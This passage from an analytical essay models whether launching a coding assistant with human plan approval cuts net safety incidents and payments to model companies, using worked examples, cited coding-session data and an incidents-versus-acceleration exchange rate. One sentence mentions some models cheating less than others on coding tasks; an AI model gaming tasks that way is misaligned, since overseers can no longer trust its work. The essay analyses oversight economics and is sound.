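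*N* is the number of tasks the entrant handles, and *d* is the share of them that is diverted. The rival has *x* incidents per task and the entrant has *y*. *M* is the number of tasks in the rest of the market, and *s* is negative if the launch makes those tasks safer. *R* is the entrant's revenue, *f* is the share of that revenue the entrant spends on models, and *g* is the share of its own revenue that the rival spends on them. The last formula assumes that the diverted customers would have paid the rival the same price.

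The net number of incidents prevented is the first term minus the second and third. The fourth term is in dollars, so it stays separate at first. If the design gap shrinks over time, the entrant has to repeat the calculation for each year.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is illustrative. The entrant handles 1,000,000 tasks a year, and the rival's agent would otherwise have done 90% of them. The rival has 40 serious incidents per 100,000 tasks and the entrant has 25.

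On the 900,000 diverted tasks, the rival would have had 360 incidents a year and the entrant has 225, so the launch avoids 135. The other 100,000 tasks are new and add 25 incidents, which leaves a net reduction of 110 a year. The first two terms combine to *N*(*dx* − *y*), which in this example is positive if the entrant's rate is below 36 incidents per 100,000 tasks.

Other products handle another 9,000,000 tasks. If the launch lowers their incident rate by 1 per 100,000, it avoids 90 more incidents, for a total of 200. If it raises their rate by 1 per 100,000, it avoids only 20 incidents overall, instead of 110. A rise of about 1.2 per 100,000 cancels the whole benefit, and with a rise of 2 the launch causes a net increase of 70 incidents.

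The break-even rise is *N*(*dx* − *y*)/*M*, so it gets smaller as the rest of the market grows. With 90,000,000 other tasks, it would be 0.12. The break-even rise also shrinks quickly if the entrant has overestimated diversion. If only 70% of its tasks are diverted, the launch prevents a net 30 incidents among its own customers, and a rise of 0.33 in the original market would cancel that reduction.

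The sign of the estimate therefore depends on spillover, which is the hardest of the four terms to measure. If the other products also have 40 incidents per 100,000 tasks, they have 3,600 a year, and the break-even rise is only 3% of that. Even if every incident were counted and safety didn't change, the totals for two successive years would differ by more than 110 about one time in five by chance. New model versions could change the rate by much more than 3% in either direction. To measure spillover, the entrant would need a comparison group, as it would to test for a shift in norms.

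The founder can still use the break-even figure without knowing the spillover. The launch helps unless it makes everyone else's work more than 3% more dangerous, and the founder can argue about whether that is likely. A rival that gives up on cautious buyers and builds for the rest, as in the line model, could easily raise the danger by more than 3%. The spillover should also include incidents at firms that adopt unsupervised agents because of the launch, counted as extra tasks.

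### Rates from real coding sessions

Real data can replace some of the invented rates. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. They called a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer kept, and collaborative if both wrote some. A scanning tool counted 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of new code from vibe coding, 0.15 from collaborative coding, and 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves.

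If vibe coding stands for the rival and collaborative coding for the entrant, the rival's rate is 0.35 above the human baseline and the entrant's is 0.03 above it. The launch would then reduce vulnerabilities if more than about 9% of the entrant's work was diverted from the rival, compared with 62.5% in the worked example.

That is probably too favourable. Programmers may choose vibe coding for quick projects where security matters less to them, and a vulnerability does not always lead to an incident. The categories also describe who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. Users corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, regardless of how they were coding. If an entrant's assistant writes all the code after a person approves the plan, these categories would class that as vibe coding, so the 0.15 may not apply to that entrant.

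### Customer revenue and spending on models

Two products with equal revenue can generate different amounts of revenue for model companies. Suppose the entrant earns $20 million a year, all of it diverted from a rival. If the rival would have spent 60% of that revenue on model calls, model companies would have received $12 million. If the entrant spends 40%, they receive $8 million, which is $4 million less, even though customers pay the same total.

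If 90% of the revenue is diverted, the rival would have earned $18 million from those customers and passed on $10.8 million to model companies. The entrant sends them $8 million, so the launch reduces their income by $2.8 million. With these spending shares, the launch reduces model companies' income whenever more than two-thirds of the entrant's revenue is diverted. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

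| Illustrative case, with $20 million of revenue | Rival would have sent | Entrant sends | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diverted, rival spends 60% and entrant 40% | $12.0m | $8.0m | −$4.0m |
| 90% diverted, same spending shares | $10.8m | $8.0m | −$2.8m |
| 90% diverted, both spend 40% | $7.2m | $8.0m | +$0.8m |
| 90% diverted, a model company owns the rival | $18.0m | $8.0m | −$10.0m |
| 90% diverted, but only from the rival's light users | about $4m | $8.0m | about +$4m |

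Who owns a product matters because everything customers pay for Claude Code or Codex goes to a company that trains frontier models. The owner can also change, and The Information reported in 2026 that SpaceX, which trains its own models, had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

The light users matter when customers pay a flat price. In one four-week period, the most active 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the fragments of text that model companies usually charge for. On average, they used about 17 times as many tokens as the other users. If the rival's customers are similar and the entrant attracts only the light ones, the rival would have spent about 23% of their payments on models, not 60%. A founder who compared the two companies' averages would report a $2.8 million fall when the launch had caused a rise of about $4 million. Charging by usage reduces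 this problem, and GitHub Copilot has moved to metered credits, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026).

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, is only a rough guide to the real spending shares. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), an investment firm's survey of more than 300 software executives, put the average margin on AI products at 45% in 2025 and projected 53% for 2026. Direct costs were therefore 55% of revenue in 2025 and projected to be 47% in 2026, and models were only part of those costs. Cursor's margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, so it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar it earned, though some of that $1.23 may have paid for running its own models. The Information also found that some startups record some of their model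 spending as marketing, which makes their margins look better. A funder should therefore ask to see the bills from model companies.

Model companies spend much of their revenue on answering requests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it on running models for customers. At that ratio, a $2.8 million fall in payments would leave about $1.1 million less for everything else, including training. The ratio is probably out of date, since Lorica (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company made an 8% operating profit in the June 2026 quarter even after paying to train new models. And $2.8 million a year is less than 0.02% of the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in six months. One small entrant has a tiny effect on the frontier in either direction, but its effect on the world's total number of incidents is also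 tiny, and the estimate has to compare the two.

### When a reviewed product uses more computing

The example gives the rival a higher spending share because it assumes that unattended agents use more computing. The best-known figures don't settle whether they do, because they compare agents with chatbots, and the entrant and the rival both sell agents. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models fix real software bugs without human help. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article gives a multiple of 10 to 50 over a simple chat request, presumably for different tasks.

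Baumann and colleagues' comparison is closer. The median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines of kept code for vibe coding and $0.92 for collaborative coding, and a clear difference remained after they adjusted for the type of request and project. Part of the difference arises because the line count includes code that a person typed, which used no tokens. An assistant that writes all the code once the user approves a plan would therefore probably cut the cost by less than two-thirds.

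Planning can save money by itself. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model 2,700 times on five programming tasks, varying the detail in the task descriptions. Cutting a full specification down to a short statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. The most useful part of the specification seemed to be concrete cases that the finished code had to handle. An entrant could ask programmers for such cases before its assistant writes a plan. Having them might also make mistakes easier to catch.

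A person watching an agent can also stop it when it isn't making progress. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, agents in the most expensive attempts at a task kept reopening and editing the same files, and these attempts were no more accurate than moderately expensive ones. Most models also used more tokens on tasks that no model could solve. ICONIQ describes a company that budgeted 10 cents for each run of an automated workflow, but the cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

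A reviewed product will use more computing if the review takes many model calls. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a programmer can challenge an assumption in a plan or add a requirement as many times as they like, and the agent writes a new version each time. Each call normally includes the whole conversation so far (*FlowPlan*, 2026). Five revisions of a plan in a 40,000-token conversation would therefore require processing at least 200,000 tokens before the agent wrote any code. Model companies charge less for text they have recently processed, but that discount may expire while the agent waits for a person to approve the plan.

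If review adds 10% to the tokens for each task, it offsets them only if it prevents at least one complete rerun in every ten tasks. An automated check that sends every command to a second model adds further calls. A team that trusts the assistant may also give it work that the team would never have given the rival's agent, and the estimate counts those tasks as new use.

The choice of model may matter more than any of this. On Cursor's coding test, the average cost per task ranged from $0.31 with Claude Haiku 5.5 to $10.51 with Claude Fable 5.2. An entrant that picks the most expensive model because that model cheats less could pay model companies far more than a careless rival that uses a cheap one.

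### The exchange rate between incidents and acceleration

The estimate now has two results, 110 fewer incidents and $2.8 million less for model companies. Adding them requires an exchange rate, which is the number of incidents that would be as bad as a given amount of money reaching model companies. This rate combines a forecast of how much the money speeds up AI with a judgment of how bad faster AI would be.

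Let *k* be the number of serious incidents that someone considers as bad as an extra $1 million for model companies. The overall result, measured in incidents, is the net number prevented minus *k* times the change in model companies' money, in millions of dollars. The table assumes no spillover, and its last column assumes that both companies spend 40% of their revenue on models.

| View of acceleration | Illustrative *k* | Result if model companies get $2.8m less | Result if they get $0.8m more |
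|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Slightly harmful | 10 | 138 | 102 |
| Very harmful | 1,000 | 2,910 | −690 |
| Beneficial | −100 | −170 | 190 |

If the launch prevents incidents and also reduces payments to model companies, anyone who thinks acceleration is harmful or neutral can support it without agreeing on *k*. Only people who want AI to develop faster, perhaps because they expect it to cure diseases, have a reason to object. If payments rise by $0.8 million, the verdict changes when *k* is about 138, so two people who accept every figure in the estimate can still disagree about the launch if their values of *k* fall on opposite sides of that number.

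Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognised this problem, writing that the lack of consensus about faster timelines makes it hard to give one answer that satisfies all readers. They also wrote that the comparison may change as AI applications affect more of what matters, because more is then lost by giving up a good application. An entrant should therefore record when it set its exchange rate and revise the rate openly.

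Another way to set the rate is to use Dickens's estimates of what it costs to cancel the harm from a dollar of subscription. At the median of 6 cents, the entrant could offset the harm from an extra $0.8 million by donating $48,000. At the mean of 87 cents, it would need to donate almost $700,000. This method avoids comparing dollars with incidents, but it is just as uncertain.

The incident count rests on a similar unstated judgment, that every serious incident is equally bad. If the entrant has fewer incidents but a larger share of them harm people who never chose the product, someone who gives those people extra weight may reject the launch on the first three terms alone.

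### Evidence to ask for

The diverted share is the easiest term to test. The entrant can ask new customers what they used before and ask teams that declined what they bought instead. A better test is to make a random selection of interested teams wait three months and see what they use in the meantime. Suppose that of 200 waiting teams, 120 use the rival's agent, 40 use another assistant with an approval step and 40 use no agent. If that other assistant is as safe as the entrant's, the launch prevents a net 40 incidents per million tasks, not 110. The test may underestimate diversion, because some teams may delay buying anything until their wait ends. Critics who say that the launch only adds revenue should have to produce the same kind of evidence.

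A founder should also name the rival and show what it had announced before it learned of the entrant's plans. Useful evidence includes release notes, product roadmaps and the settings the rival sells to large customers. How customers work also matters, because a rival's "autonomous" agent may get more supervision than advertised. In ICONIQ's survey, almost half of companies said a person had to step in on at least 30% of their agents' tasks.

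For code review, the entrant should supply a measured catch rate, the number of false alarms, and a description of the errors in the test. In the test reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)*, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before adding the code to a project, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. A company that tested only the first kind would overstate its protection. These results also set a standard for human review, because the rival could buy such a reviewer. The entrant therefore needs to know which bugs its programmers catch that the software misses.

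Commitments deserve the most weight when breaking them would cost the company something, such as customer refunds. A funder can ask whether the commitment covers the catch rate as well as the approval step, and whether it would bind anyone who buys the company. The funder can also ask what the company would do under a specific pressure, such as a large customer offering to double its contract if the approval step is removed.

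### Signs of an excuse

A founder can make this argument sincerely and be wrong, or use it to justify a decision made for other reasons. Several signs suggest the second:

- The founder tells safety funders that the rival would have won every customer, and tells investors that the product will open up new markets.
- The rival has no name, or is always the most reckless company in the industry, even though the customers would mostly have used something else.
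- The estimate includes good effects on the rest of the market and leaves out bad ones.
- The company tracks how quickly users click "approve" but has never planted a faulty plan to see whether they notice.
- The approval step has become weaker since launch, but the company still quotes the incident rate from the first version.
- The exchange rate changes whenever revenue grows, or nobody has written one down.
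- Nobody can describe a result that would have stopped the launch.

A small company may show one or two of these signs because it lacks time or data. The last sign is the easiest to prevent. Before building the product, the founder can write down the lowest diverted share and the lowest catch rate that would justify a launch, and give the note to someone who is free to publish it.
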